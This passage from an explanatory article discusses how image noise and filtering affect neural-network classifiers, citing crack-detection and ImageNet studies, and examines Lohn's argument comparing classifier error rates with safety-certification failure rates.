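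Speckle leaves no such majority of correct pixels because it alters every value, so the median is only a better estimate. For Gaussian noise on a uniform patch, the median of nine values leaves 41% of the noise, while a plain average leaves 33%. Both filters are less effective when the noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels. In a radar image made from a single measurement, the median also darkens the picture by about 25%, because more than half the values in a skewed distribution of this kind are below its mean.

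### What filtering costs

The same median filter can erase real objects from a clean picture. A crack one pixel wide running down a pale wall fills only three of the filter's nine positions, so the median is the brightness of the wall and the crack disappears. A crack two pixels wide survives because it fills six positions when the filter is centred on it.

Crack inspection is a practical case where noise matters. Chianese, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of image noise on crack detection performance*, fine-tuned three networks on 1,000 real photographs of concrete with and without cracks. Accuracy on the clean photographs was between 84.7% and 87.3%. When they trained and tested the networks on photographs with artificial salt-and-pepper noise, Inception v3 reached about 78% and ResNet-101 about 70%. Training on noisy photographs therefore did not restore the lost accuracy, perhaps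 because a thin crack and a row of dark noise pixels look alike.

They also tried sharpening and an adaptive filter, which smooths more where the picture varies less. The adaptive filter left Inception v3 at about 78.5%. Sharpening raised ResNet-101 to about 78% but lowered Inception v3 to 69%. With such a small training set, chance could explain part of differences this size. They did not test a median filter, which suits this noise better but might have removed the thinnest cracks.

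Yim and Sohn fine-tuned Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs that had passed through one of three smoothing filters, none of them a median filter. Filtering alone did not significantly improve accuracy on noisy pictures, and it lowered accuracy on clean ones. They then combined the features from two copies of the network, one given the original picture and the other a filtered version. With the best filter, this raised accuracy at the second noise level by 5.4 points for Gaussian noise, 3.9 for salt-and-pepper noise and 3.0 for speckle. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed about the same, since the network still received the original, but the double network needs about twice the computation.

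These gains are much smaller than the recovery Hosseini and colleagues describe, and the filters may explain part of the difference. Yim and Sohn's best filter was a bilateral filter, which preserves edges by giving little weight to neighbouring pixels of very different brightness, so it also tends to preserve isolated black and white pixels. Training on noisy images is the main alternative to filtering, and it needs no extra step when the network is in use.

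### Lohn's argument about safety certification

In an argument about certification, Lohn says that accuracy declines gradually as pictures get worse, but that even on clean pictures the error rate is far above what critical systems allow. Lohn thus disputes both parts of the common claim that AI is brittle, meaning that it works very well under the conditions it was built for and fails abruptly outside them.

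Safety standards assign levels that correspond roughly to tolerated failure rates. Lohn offers these rates as a guide, since some standards do not assign probabilities to software errors.

| Standard | Least strict level | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | 1 failure in 1,000 hours | 1 in a billion hours |
| Cars | 1 in a million hours | 1 in 100 million hours |
| General industrial, continuous use | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 million hours |
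| General industrial, occasional use | 1 in 10 uses | 1 in 10,000 uses |

In 2020 the best ImageNet classifiers had top-1 accuracies in the upper 80s in percent, so they failed on more than one image in ten. Their top-5 accuracies were in the upper 90s, which meant more than one failure in a hundred. A camera that classifies ten pictures a second classifies 36,000 an hour. To fail only once in 1,000 hours, it would need an accuracy of 99.999997%, and the least strict safety level for cars allows only a thousandth of that failure rate.

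This calculation counts every wrong label as a system failure, which is too strict for many uses. A car, for example, can compare successive pictures or check the camera against radar. Lohn acknowledges that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. Two parts that each fail once in 100 uses would then fail together once in 10,000. But noise undermines this independence, because two parts that analyse the same noisy picture may fail together, as AlexNet and GoogLeNet did when they labelled almost everything a bottle.

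The claim of gradual decline is weaker than the claim about clean error. Lohn writes that some of the curves fall more suddenly than others. In Yim and Sohn's test, Inception v3 scored 64.7% under the mildest Gaussian noise and 88.2% under the mildest JPEG compression. Its clean accuracy was presumably at least 88.2%, so the mildest Gaussian noise lowered it by at least 23 points. VGG-19 dropped abruptly, losing more than 80 points when salt-and-pepper noise altered a tenth of the pixels. SWAG, trained on billions of pictures, lost only 2.5 points under the same noise. Whether the decline is gradual depends on the network and the noise, so Lohn's conclusion does not hold for all image classifiers.

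Accuracy can also seem to fall gradually on a plot while the failure rate, which matters to a certifier, rises abruptly. In the earlier flat-boundary example, doubling σ from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered accuracy by only one percentage point but made failures about 6,000 times as common.

Lohn proposes that certifiers define degrees of departure from the training data, estimate how often each will occur, and set a tolerated failure rate for each. This would connect laboratory tests to risk in use, and it shows why noise matters more as networks improve. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is very noisy and the network mislabels 85% of those. The noise hardly changes the overall error rate if the network also mislabels 10% of clean pictures, but it makes errors about 850 times as common if the network mislabels only one clean picture in a million.

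How often noise occurs is hard to estimate because noisy images tend to come in runs. A failing cable or a dark road can affect thousands of images in a row. A component with a low average error rate over a year could still be wrong most of the time for an hour, and comparing consecutive images would give little protection then.
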